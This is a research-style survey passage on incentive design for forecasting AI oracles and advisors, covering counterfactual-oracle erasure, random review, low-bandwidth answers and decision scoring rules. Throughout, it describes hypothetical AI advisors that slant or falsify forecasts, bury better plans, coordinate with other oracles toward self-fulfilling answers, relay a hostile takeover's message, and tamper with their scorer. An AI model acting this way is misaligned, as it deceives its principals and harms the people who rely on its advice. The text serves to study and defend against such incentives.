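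The method is even harder to use when the oracle has to invent a plan. Somebody has to read the plan and carry it out before it can be scored. People then see the answer in exactly the episodes where the oracle is rewarded, so it can again increase its reward by influencing them. Operators can avoid this when a sealed machine can test the plan, as with a piece of software. They can't test a plan for a hospital's night shifts that way, so there the method works only for plans that people already have.

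Armstrong's contest announcement, *Contest* (2019), shows how to set up such a choice. A funder with a million possible research projects asks the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. Whenever the answer is erased, the funder is committed to picking two teams at random, supporting both for a year and comparing their results.

If the oracle names only its favourite team, though, the random pair will include that team in about two of every million erasures. The funder would do better to ask for a forecast for every team and score the forecasts for the two it happens to support.

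The hospital could do the same with a list of 20 staffing plans, including plans A and B. The advisor forecasts the value of each plan, and after an erasure the managers carry out one chosen at random. Only the forecast for that plan counts toward the advisor's reward. If plan A is chosen, the managers have to try it despite their reluctance, so they can measure its value, which they couldn't do when they turned it down. The advisor's best forecasts are then 10 for A and 4 for B.

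The managers have to carry out the plan chosen by lot. If they would drop plan A after a week, the advisor's best forecast for A is the value of one week of it followed by confusion. The staff may also cooperate less with a plan chosen by lot than with one the managers believe in, in which case even an accurate forecast understates what A could achieve.

### What the erasures cost

Whenever the advice is erased, the principal must act without it. Advice to adopt plan A was worth 3 to the hospital on average. If a randomly chosen plan is worth 1 on average and advice is erased with a probability of 5%, the hospital loses an average of 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.1 per occasion, which seems reasonable.

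A bigger problem is how long training takes. If the hospital revises its shifts once a month, a 5% erasure rate gives the advisor an average of one scored answer every 20 months. At the same rate, a service that handles 10,000 short-term forecasts a day would get about 500 scored answers daily. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this kind of training can be slow and expensive and gives up some chances to learn. It would help to train the model on historical records first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

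Even if erasures do little harm on average, one might remove the forecast that would have warned the hospital about a dangerous shift pattern. Exempting urgent questions from erasure would prevent that loss, but the answers to them would never count towards the advisor's reward. If the advisor can tell which questions are exempt, it has no incentive to answer them accurately, even though accuracy matters most there.

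The principal also gives up ordinary conversation. The operators must specify a question completely before they ask it, and Armstrong warns that they can't hold long discussions with the oracle to clarify terms. Much of a human advisor's usefulness comes from such discussions, which can reveal that the client has asked the wrong question.

### Random review, and erasure as ordinary training

The design is close to standard machine learning. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates it in machine learning terms. The model trains by comparing its answers with correct labels, which those answers do not influence. Training continues while people use the model, so it can adjust as the world changes. A random draw selects the training cases, and an "erasure" is a case it selects.

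The second ingredient provides most of the protection against manipulation, while the random draw guards against a model that behaves well on training cases and badly on the cases people use. Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* for a system in which a human evaluator reviews a small random share of decisions. The system makes each decision before a draw determines whether the evaluator will review it. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't distinguish the reviewed cases from the rest, so if it behaves well on the reviewed cases, it must also behave well on the others.

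Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick training cases. It is useful as a robust fallback if less demanding methods fail. However, the guarantee only covers typical cases. If one answer in a million would be disastrous, reviewing a random 1% of the million has only a 1% chance of including it.

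Random review also loses some of the protection of erasure when the evaluator reads the advisor's answer, because slanted text can then raise the rating. Dai points to an alternative in which people see the question but not the answer, and write their own response for comparison. The advisor then earns its reward by predicting their response. One of Dai's suggestions for the contest was to have an oracle predict the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, if nobody saw the prediction. This method avoids testing a plan in the world, but it rewards ideas people would have had anyway, perhaps delivered sooner. An advisor would lose reward by proposing a better staffing plan than the managers could devise.

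Holtman removes the need to erase any real answers. The oracle learns a model of the world and plans with an edited copy, in which people always see a blank screen whatever it answers. It chooses the answer that would be most accurate in that imagined world, then displays it in the real one, where people can read every answer.

The learning system must then predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, although it has no examples of them doing so. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, a week in which the hospital's managers asked only about laundry costs shows how they arrange shifts without staffing advice. This is much less burdensome than erasure, but it provides no direct check on whether the blank-screen forecast was right. Rubi and Johannes warn that without such a check, training may favour a picture of the unread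 world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws on a related idea of disconnecting a predictor from its effects. But its predictor is trained on a fixed dataset, so its answers to users never feed back into its training.

### The short-answer oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can write. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list fixed in advance, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". For more open questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allow only shorter ones. The reward depends on what happens after people act on the answer. An oracle that picks a stock, for example, gets a larger reward the better that stock performs relative to the others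 on the list.

This limits persuasion, but the advisor's pay still depends on whether people adopt its plan. Suppose the hospital's advisor can answer only "A" or "B", so it can't send a slanted message about the night staff. If its pay equals the realised results, B still earns it 3.6 and A only 3.0, so it recommends B, the weaker plan.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion for research funding avoids that problem. The funder supports the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. Because the oracle's choice is always adopted, rewarding results also rewards quality, relative to a random alternative. The drawback is that the funder lets the oracle make the decision, though only from the projects on the list.

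Answers can still be self-fulfilling, because people read the ones that aren't rewarded. The design works best for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not people read it. It is least suited to questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely.

Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both gain when people read it. A single oracle rewarded over a long series of questions could do the same alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose using questions that can be split into parts, and checking and rewarding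 the answer to each part before asking the next.

### Asking again after an erasure

People whose answer is erased will want to ask again. Suppose that for company 20 they always ask a second counterfactual oracle when the first answer is erased, and give up if the second is erased too. The second oracle is rewarded only when both answers are erased, so its best forecast is 6. But people usually do read that forecast, and the profit is then 7.8. The first oracle's reward depends on the profit after its own answer is erased, so its best forecast is about 7.8. With a third oracle to ask, the first would forecast about 8.9. As more oracles are added, the first forecast gets closer to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was meant to avoid.

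Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The rule is hard to enforce because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, users can rephrase a question or break it into parts. Even an answer to a different question can reveal some of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

A participant in the discussion under *Contest* proposed a blunter rule. After erasing a forecast that looks *N* days ahead, the operators stop using oracles for *N* days. They could compensate their clients from "erasure insurance", which should be cheap because erasures are rare. The pause also deals with rephrased questions, since no oracle is available to answer them. It would be a nuisance after erasing a forecast of next week's prices, but erasing a forecast for a year-long comparison of research teams would leave the operators without oracles for a year.

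### Oracles that read one another

A pause at one organisation does not affect oracles elsewhere. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody will see its answer, but expects people to see the other's.

In the company example, suppose investors react to whichever forecast they can see. When the first oracle's answer is erased, they read the second's, so the first oracle's best forecast is 4.2 + 0.6*y*, where *y* is the second's forecast. Likewise, the second oracle's best forecast is 4.2 + 0.6*x*, where *x* is the first's. Both equations hold only when both forecasts are 10.5. The oracles can reach this point without planning to or even knowing about each other. If both start at 6, the profits recorded during their erasures move each forecast to 7.8, then to 8.88, and on towards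 10.5.

A commenter on Dai's post traced the problem to uncoordinated random draws. If one shared draw erased both answers, each oracle would learn from a world with neither forecast, and both would answer 6. That works if every developer whose forecasts affect the same outcome joins the scheme. Competing companies would have to go without forecasts at the same time, and a company that broke the agreement then would have the only forecast in the market.

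Rubi and Johannes consider asking what would happen in a world where nobody can build an oracle. That would remove the interaction, but they know of no way to train for it, because no real episodes take place in such a world. The answers would also be less relevant to our world. They suggest, more practically, imagining a simple stand-in that gives fixed forecasts. If the stand-in always forecasts 6 for company 20, the oracle's best answer is 7.8. That answer is at least stable, and it takes some account of people's reactions. Someone other than the oracle still has to choose the stand-in.

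Another version of the problem involves messages from the future. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed that people commit to writing, a week after any erasure, the most useful message they can to their past selves, and have the oracle predict it. The same entrant warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people who might still have prevented the takeover. Erasure doesn't prevent this, because the takeover happens in the world the oracle is predicting. Oracles with overlapping forecast periods could relay such a message back over many years.

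Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in another, one where the erasure never happened, and that it might not reason that way. Pausing after each erasure would stop the relay but would not prevent a single step within one forecast period. The scenario requires a takeover that is already on its way, so it matters most for long forecasts made when such a takeover is a serious possibility. Short forecast periods are a sensible precaution in any case.

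### Tampering with the scorer

Everything so far assumes that the automatic scorer works. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Dai's post that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. The oracle's reward is whatever number the scorer computes, which may not be the score the designers intended. Making the scorer hard to hack has the same problem as confining the oracle, because the designers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

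Dai replied that the design at least gives an oracle little to corrupt. The sealed answer is stored, the true figure arrives independently, and the scorer only measures the distance between them. That would be much harder for an oracle to corrupt than a person who reads its answer and then decides what the right answer was. But Dai came to agree that a problem remains, because a model that optimizes for the true distance and one that optimizes for the computed number behave identically in training until the second finds a way to cheat.

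The defence is also weaker for plans than for numbers. A machine can score a profit forecast just by subtracting one figure from another. Dai's proposal to predict forum posts needs a machine-learning model to judge how similar two pieces of writing are, and Dai acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model. Dai's fallback was a simpler measure of similarity. Counting shared words would be harder to attack, but it would give nearly full marks to a staffing plan that differed from the right one only by the word "not".

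## Scoring forecasts when the forecast decides which plan is tried

In the erasure scheme for the hospital's 20 staffing plans, only the results of plans chosen at random counted towards the advisor's reward. The managers would rather read the forecasts every time, carry out the plan that looks best and score the advisor on how that plan turns out. That would give the advisor a reason to lie about which plan is best, even though it looks like a fair test of accuracy.

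### When the forecast changes nothing

Suppose first that the advisor forecasts tomorrow's rain, which it can't affect. It reports a probability *r* and receives the squared-error penalty (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the advisor believes that the chance of rain is *p*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

As with the counterfactual oracle, the advisor can change only the (*r* − *p*)² term in its expected penalty, and that term is zero when it reports honestly. An advisor that believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 50%.

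The squared-error penalty is strictly proper, meaning that the honest report does better on average than any other. Under a rule that is merely proper, no report does better than the honest one, but others may do equally well, so the rule can be useless. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying an expert $5 whatever the forecast. The expert loses nothing by being honest but has no reason to be accurate.

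Even an honest advisor expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. This does no harm in weather forecasting, because a forecaster can't pick an easier day to forecast. But an advisor that influences which plan the managers try can lower its expected penalty by steering them toward one whose outcome is easier to predict.

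### Burying the better plan

Suppose the managers count a staffing plan as a success if sick leave falls within six months. Plan A has a 0.6 chance of success, plan B has a 0.1 chance, and the advisor knows both figures. The managers ask the advisor to forecast each plan's chance of success, carry out the plan with the higher forecast, and apply the squared-error penalty only to that plan's forecast.

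If the advisor forecasts honestly, the managers try plan A, and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The advisor can reduce that to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by reporting 0.05 for A, the better plan, and an honest 0.1 for B, because the managers then try B.

Nobody tries plan A, so no result contradicts the false forecast. An audit of the advisor's record wouldn't reveal it either, because when the managers do try plans that the advisor gives a 10% chance, about 10% of those plans succeed.

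An advisor paid for the accuracy of its forecasts can earn the most by recommending a plan that is certain to fail, because its forecast then carries no penalty for uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a case in which the best action leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a quadratic rule where higher scores are better, an honest forecast earns 1/*m* for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. Paying for realised results has its faults, but it doesn't favour a plan for being certain to fail.

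Scoring the advisor on how much it improves an earlier forecast gives it a different reason to lie. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

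### Why no scoring rule can fix it

One might hope to find a cleverer formula than squared error. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that none exists under the following conditions:

- An advisor forecasts the result of every available plan.
- The principal turns the forecasts into a choice by a fixed decision rule with no randomness, such as always taking the plan with the best forecast.
- The principal sees the result of the chosen plan only, so pay can depend on the forecasts and on that result but not on what another plan would have done.

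Under these conditions, no scoring rule makes an honest set of forecasts strictly better for the advisor than every other set.

Suppose two advisors both believe plan A has a 0.6 chance of success, but one gives plan B a 0.1 chance and the other gives it 0.2. Either honest report leads the managers to choose A. Because the advisors agree about A, they expect the same pay as each other from any given report that leads to A. If one of the two honest reports has higher expected pay, the advisor who believes the other one does better by lying about B. If both have the same expected pay, neither advisor expects to earn more by reporting honestly about B than by giving the other's report.

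In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues extend the result to markets in which several experts revise a shared forecast, and to any decision rule that sometimes gives a plan no chance of being tried. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises it differently. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, the forecasts for untried actions can affect a proper score only by changing which action the principal takes.

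The theorem rules out only a strict incentive for honesty about every plan at once. A principal can avoid this limit by choosing a plan at random, or by giving up on honest forecasts for the rejected plans.

### A chance for every plan

In the repair by Chen and colleagues, the principal draws the plan at random, giving every plan on the list some chance, and then divides the advisor's score by the chosen plan's probability of being drawn. A decision rule that gives every plan a nonzero chance has "full support".

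Suppose the managers try the plan with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. The table compares the advisor's expected penalties for honesty and for the lie about plan A.

| Choice and scoring | Honest forecasts | A reported as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better forecast, plain penalty | 0.24 | **0.09** |
| Random draw, plain penalty | 0.23 | **0.11** |
| Random draw, penalty divided by probability | **0.33** | 0.63 |

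Randomness alone barely helps, because the managers catch the lie only 5% of the time. Dividing the score by that probability makes each catch count 20 times as much, which makes honesty the better strategy.

To see why this works in general, write *d*ₐ for the probability that the managers try plan *a*, *r*ₐ for the advisor's forecast and *p*ₐ for its true belief. The expected penalty is a sum over all the plans:

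Σ *d*ₐ × (1/*d*ₐ) × [(*r*ₐ − *p*ₐ)² + *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)] = Σ [(*r*ₐ − *p*ₐ)² + *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)]

The probabilities cancel, leaving the total penalty the advisor would expect if the managers could try every plan and score every forecast. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 whether plan A has a 95%, 50% or 5% chance of being tried. Each forecast appears in only one term, so misreporting A by 0.55 adds 0.55² = 0.3025 to the expected penalty and doesn't reduce the penalty for B. The cancellation fails if any *d*ₐ is zero, because that plan's term drops out of the sum and the advisor can report anything for that plan.

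Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its marks by that chance, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

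The erasure scheme for the 20 staffing plans was a simple case of the same idea. It gave every plan an equal chance, so it needed no weights, but it ignored the results of the plans the managers chose on their merits. The weighted score uses those results too.

The managers can read the forecasts and argue about them before setting each plan's probability of being tried. As Wang and Pfeiffer point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters need only trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. So if the advisor persuades the managers to raise plan A's probability from 60% to 95%, the advisor's expected reward doesn't change. Its pay is independent of adoption on average, even though the pay depends on the measured results of plans that people carried out after reading the advice.

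This requires that a plan's prospects not depend on how the managers come to choose it. If a rousing message makes the staff work harder at plan A, the advisor can change *p*, so its forecast alters the outcome it predicts.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether simple learning programs respond to these incentives. A principal chose between two urns and wanted a "red" one, with two-thirds red balls, rather than a "blue" one, with one-third. Several agents received private information about the urns and took turns revising a shared forecast. With random choice and weighted scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the system trained as efficiently as a single agent with all the information. When the principal always took the urn with the better forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the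 choice. The decisions were still often surprisingly good, which suggests that the manipulation can be hard to detect from results alone. Each agent was a small table of adjustable numbers, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how a language model would behave.

### What the random draw costs

Sometimes the managers have to carry out a plan they believe is worse. With a 5% chance of trying B, the overall chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.575, or one fewer success in every 40 decisions on average. That is a small loss in exchange for honest forecasts, though not for the patients and staff who live through plan B.

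The more awkward problem is the size of the payments. If the managers try plan B and it succeeds, the honest forecast of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.81, which the weighting raises to 16.2. This happens once in 200 decisions, but it accounts for almost all the variation in the advisor's reward, which has an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the hospital revises its shifts every month, this will happen about once in 17 years.

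This gets worse as plan B becomes less likely to be tried. At a 1% chance, the advisor would lose 81 for the same success. Chen and colleagues prove that the principal's worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. That is a budget problem for someone paying experts in money, but for developers training an advisor, the problem is that rare, enormous rewards make it hard to tell a bad forecast from bad luck.

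Long lists of plans make this harder. With 20 plans, the managers can't give each rejected plan a 5% chance without making all the plans equally likely. They could give each one 0.5% instead, but they would still try a plan other than their favourite 9.5% of the time and would have to multiply some payments by 200.

The managers also have to obey the draw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to risk undesirable actions may not be credible. Suppose the hospital's managers officially use a 95% to 5% draw but quietly draw again whenever it picks the plan they like less. They still divide the penalty by 0.95, so the advisor is again penalized less for burying plan A (0.095) than for being honest (0.253), even though the paperwork looks fine.

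Some plans are too dangerous to try even once in a thousand decisions. The managers can cross these off before they consult the advisor. They can't safely cross off a plan because the advisor predicts disaster, since the advisor could then bury any plan by predicting one, and nobody would test the prediction. (With a single advisor, Chen and colleagues do find strictly proper schemes that rule out a plan after certain forecasts. But such forecasts are exceptional, and a tiny change to any of them can restore the plan's chance, so this is little help in practice.)

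### Asking only for a recommendation

For a principal who won't choose at random, Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert which action to take and offering the expert a percentage of the profit. The expert makes no forecasts about rejected actions that would need testing, so the principal can follow the recommendation every time.

The principal can also get an honest forecast for the recommended plan. One suitable score is the squared-error penalty with a bonus for success:

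*x* − (*r* − *x*)²

where *x* is again 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest advisor expects a bonus of *p* and a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves *p*². That is 0.36 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the advisor recommends A and forecasts 0.6. The bonus more than makes up for A being harder to predict.

The bonus also pays the advisor for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is unavoidable when the principal always follows the recommendation. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper rule for a single expert amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Under the score above, the advisor in effect buys shares that each pay 1 if the plan succeeds, at a price that starts at zero and rises with every purchase. It stops buying when the price reaches the probability it assigns to success, so the number of shares it buys reveals its forecast.

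They also prove that the principal can't strictly reward honesty about anything else to do with the recommended plan's outcome. The advisor will reveal the plan's expected value, but paying it for accuracy about the spread of possible results, or the chance of a particular one, would lead it to recommend plans for which that detail is easy to predict. If the hospital wants to know the chance of a dispute with the night staff, a recommendation rule gives the advisor no reason to reveal it. The managers might get around this by asking a second advisor for that forecast after they have committed themselves to the plan. But if a worrying answer can still change their minds, the second forecast affects the decision and the same incentive problem returns.

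These results assume that the principal does what the advisor recommends. The hospital's managers sometimes refuse, which gives the advisor a stake in persuading them. Suppose the score counts only if they adopt the plan. They adopt plan A 30% of the time after an honest forecast of 0.6, and 40% of the time after an exaggerated forecast of 0.7. If they adopt it, the exaggeration lowers the advisor's expected score from 0.36 to 0.35. But averaged over adoptions and refusals, the advisor expects 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 from the honest forecast and 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 from the exaggerated one.

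So recommendation rules still tie the advisor's pay to whether its plan is adopted. They suit a principal who has already decided to trust the advisor's choice and whose measure of success leaves out nothing important. Such a principal benefits from an advisor that wants the project to go well. If either condition fails, the principal is again paying for realised results, which gives the advisor an incentive to slant its message.

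A forecaster has a similar stake when the decision is whether to go ahead with a single plan. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, consider a lender who asks a recommender in the borrower's community how likely the borrower is to repay. The lender makes the loan only if the forecast is above 60%, and scores the forecast only if the loan is made. A recommender who believes the chance of repayment is 30% earns nothing by saying so, but expects to earn 0.40 by reporting just over 60%.

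One idea they discuss is to pay a flat amount when no loan goes ahead, set at what an honest recommender would expect exactly at the threshold. Here that is 0.52, so the doubtful recommender now does better by being honest. The lender learns that the chance of repayment is too low but not how low, because every forecast below 60% pays the same. (York and colleagues stress that the scoring rule must give its lowest expected score at the lender's threshold. The ordinary quadratic rule bottoms out at 50%, so thresholds below that need a lopsided rule.)

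A recommender who believes the probability is 90% expects a payment of 0.82 if the loan goes ahead and 0.52 if it doesn't. The flat payment stops recommenders from pushing bad loans but leaves them with an interest in getting good ones approved. York and colleagues also design schemes for many recommenders who report at the same time. No recommender knows what the others will report, so each has to allow for the possibility that any loan will go ahead. This uncertainty replaces the random draw, but it is absent when a hospital has only one advisor.

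### Cancelling the advisor's own interest

All these schemes assume that the advisor cares only about its score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) drops that assumption. In his example, a small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster about rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

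Suppose the kickback is worth 0.05 to the forecaster, on the same scale as the squared-error penalty, and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 50%. A forecaster who believes 40% can report 50%. The false report adds 0.01 to the expected penalty but earns the 0.05 kickback, so the forecaster expects to gain 0.04 by lying.

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct the forecaster's private benefit from the payment. The mayor pays an ordinary score but subtracts 0.05 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster is left with the ordinary score and a reason to be honest. Boutilier proves that every proper scheme for such an expert is an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The payment has to depend on the decision to make the expert's total gain independent of it.

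The mayor doesn't need to reveal how she will decide, because she can promise to deduct the forecaster's benefit from whichever decision she makes. But she must know roughly how large that benefit is. If she knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if she always deducts the same point in each range, such as the lower end. For example, she may know only that the kickback is worth between 0.03 and 0.05, and deduct 0.03. The forecaster can then gain up to 0.02 by lying, enough to make it worth shifting the forecast by about 14 percentage points. The lies that matter occur when the forecaster's belief is near 50%, where the mayor loses little by making the wrong choice.

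Getting a forecaster to give a forecast at all can cost more than keeping the forecast honest. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway may prefer to say nothing and collect the kickback. To prevent this, the mayor may have to pay as much as the largest difference her decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier notes that managers can avoid this expense by requiring their employees to give forecasts. Developers can likewise train an advisor to answer every question.

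The method is less useful for advisors that propose plans, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the mayor will find out whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony. If she could learn only the result of the option she chose, she would need to combine the deduction with random choice and weighting. Second, it requires a figure for the advisor's interest. Developers can look up a bonus they wrote into the reward, but they have no figure for a motive the model has kept from earlier training.

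### Forecasting a stand-in for the result

Random choice is necessary because forecasts are scored against the result of whichever plan is carried out. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, instead score them against something the principal can observe whatever she decides. In their main scheme, the principal has a private, imperfect signal about one of the plans, and she pays the experts according to how well they predict that signal.

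The hospital's managers could get such a signal from a one-week pilot on a single ward, with the result sealed before the advisor makes its forecasts. Suppose the pilot goes well two-thirds of the time for a plan that would succeed and one-third of the time for a plan that would fail, the same odds that Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. If a plan's chance of success is *p*, its pilot goes well with probability (1 + *p*)/3. An honest advisor that gives plan A a 0.6 chance of success and plan B a 0.1 chance therefore forecasts 0.533 for plan A's pilot and 0.367 for plan B's. The managers can calculate the original chances from these forecasts and adopt plan A outright. If they pilot only one plan, they need to hide which one from the advisor, or it will have no reason to be careful about the other.

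The managers' decision can't change the sealed result, so the advisor's pay is fully independent of adoption, without randomization or enormous payments. But the managers have to know how closely the signal tracks success, or learn this from earlier decisions. The advisor's information must also be related to the pilot only through the plan's real prospects. If the advisor knows that the pilot ward has an unusually keen head nurse, it will raise its forecast for the pilot, and the managers will take this as evidence that the plan works.

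A noisy signal also weakens the incentive to be honest. Reporting plan A's chance of success as 0.05 instead of 0.6 changes the forecast for its pilot by only a third as much, so even if plan A is certain to be piloted, the expected penalty for the lie falls to a ninth, from 0.3025 to about 0.034. That is still enough to keep an advisor honest if it has no other interest in the decision, but a small bonus for user satisfaction could outweigh it.

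Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a principal who has no signal of her own. In the first, she gives one expert a share of her profit in return for its signal, then uses that signal to score the forecasters. Only that expert has a stake in the result. In the second, she collects signals from two experts and pays each for agreeing with the other, using their record on similar tasks to penalise blind agreement. This works even when results take years to arrive, provided that the two experts don't collude with each other or with the forecasters. In simulations of the main scheme, the learning agents did about as well as a statistical model given all their information. But the simulated principal had a signal as good as any agent's, and a hospital seeking advice on a new kind of plan may not have one.

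## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and advisors scored against each other

Most scoring schemes for choosing among plans assume that a plan's chance of success doesn't depend on what the advisor says about it. But if the hospital's managers announce that the advisor gives the new shifts a 90% chance of success, the staff may work harder to make them succeed, whereas after a forecast of 10% they may not bother. The forecast then affects the result even if there is only one plan and the managers have already adopted it.

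Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step cycle in which developers optimise a model and the world then shifts in response to it. This can make a forecast come true or prove it wrong. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* gives examples of both. A high score for unemployment risk can be self-fulfilling, while a low score for a pneumonia patient can defeat itself by misleading the staff who decide on treatment.

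### Paid to make the result predictable

Suppose the managers publish a forecast *r*, and the staff's reaction makes the chance of success 0.1 + 0.8*r*. The advisor receives the usual squared-error penalty.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | **0.10** |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | **0.10** |

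A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that stays accurate after publication, but it also carries the largest expected penalty. The expected penalty for a forecast *r* is 0.25 − 0.6(*r* − 0.5)², so the advisor does better the further it moves from the honest forecast. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.01 to the penalty for inaccuracy but removes 0.16 for uncertainty, because the outcome of a plan with a 90% chance of success is easier to predict than that of a plan with an even chance.

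The advisor does as well by forecasting certain failure as by forecasting certain success. Its reward gives it a strong reason to push the plan towards one extreme but no reason to prefer either, so any slight motive left over from earlier training could determine whether the plan has a 10% or a 90% chance of success.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. On the example's response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. But the AI minimizes its expected squared-error penalty by forecasting a 100% chance of a run. The actual chance is then about 95% and the expected penalty is 0.054, while no low forecast gets the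 expected penalty below about 0.078.

### How far a proper score can go wrong

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the advisor believes will happen once the forecast is out. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it earns the highest expected score, taking into account its own influence on the outcome. It is "performatively stable" if no other forecast would score better in expectation against the probabilities that result from publishing it. With a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the hospital example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

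They prove that no strictly proper score guarantees that the optimal forecast is honest. For any such score, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a world in which a different forecast scores higher. They can do this even if outcome probabilities always change by less than the forecast does, so that there is only one fixed point. If the function from forecasts to outcome probabilities is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest forecast is optimal is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome.

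This happens because a small lie barely reduces accuracy. Misreporting by one percentage point adds only about 0.0001 to the squared error, but the gain from shifting the outcome is proportional to the size of the lie, so some small lie nearly always improves the advisor's expected score. Suppose the staff react weakly to the forecast *r*, and the chance of success is 0.24 + 0.2*r*. The honest forecast is 0.3, but the forecast that gives the advisor the best expected score is about 0.233, which produces a chance of about 0.287.

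Oesterheld and colleagues also put an upper limit on the error. The limit is the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome, multiplied by how steeply the score rises with certainty and divided by how sharply it falls with inaccuracy. For a yes-or-no outcome under the squared-error penalty, the error is at most half the influence, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

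This suggests choosing a score that punishes inaccuracy sharply and rewards certainty only gently. For yes-or-no outcomes, a score built from exponential functions can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But it penalizes a misreport of the same size exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might forecast accurately near two-thirds but not near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a small error has this flaw. With three or more outcomes, this approach fails because the smallest guaranteed error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

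To estimate the typical size of the errors, they simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score, with a randomly generated linear response each time. These were toy models, but they weren't designed to encourage dishonest forecasts. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within the time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The forecast's average distance from the honest fixed point was 0.152.

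### Training that takes the outcome as given

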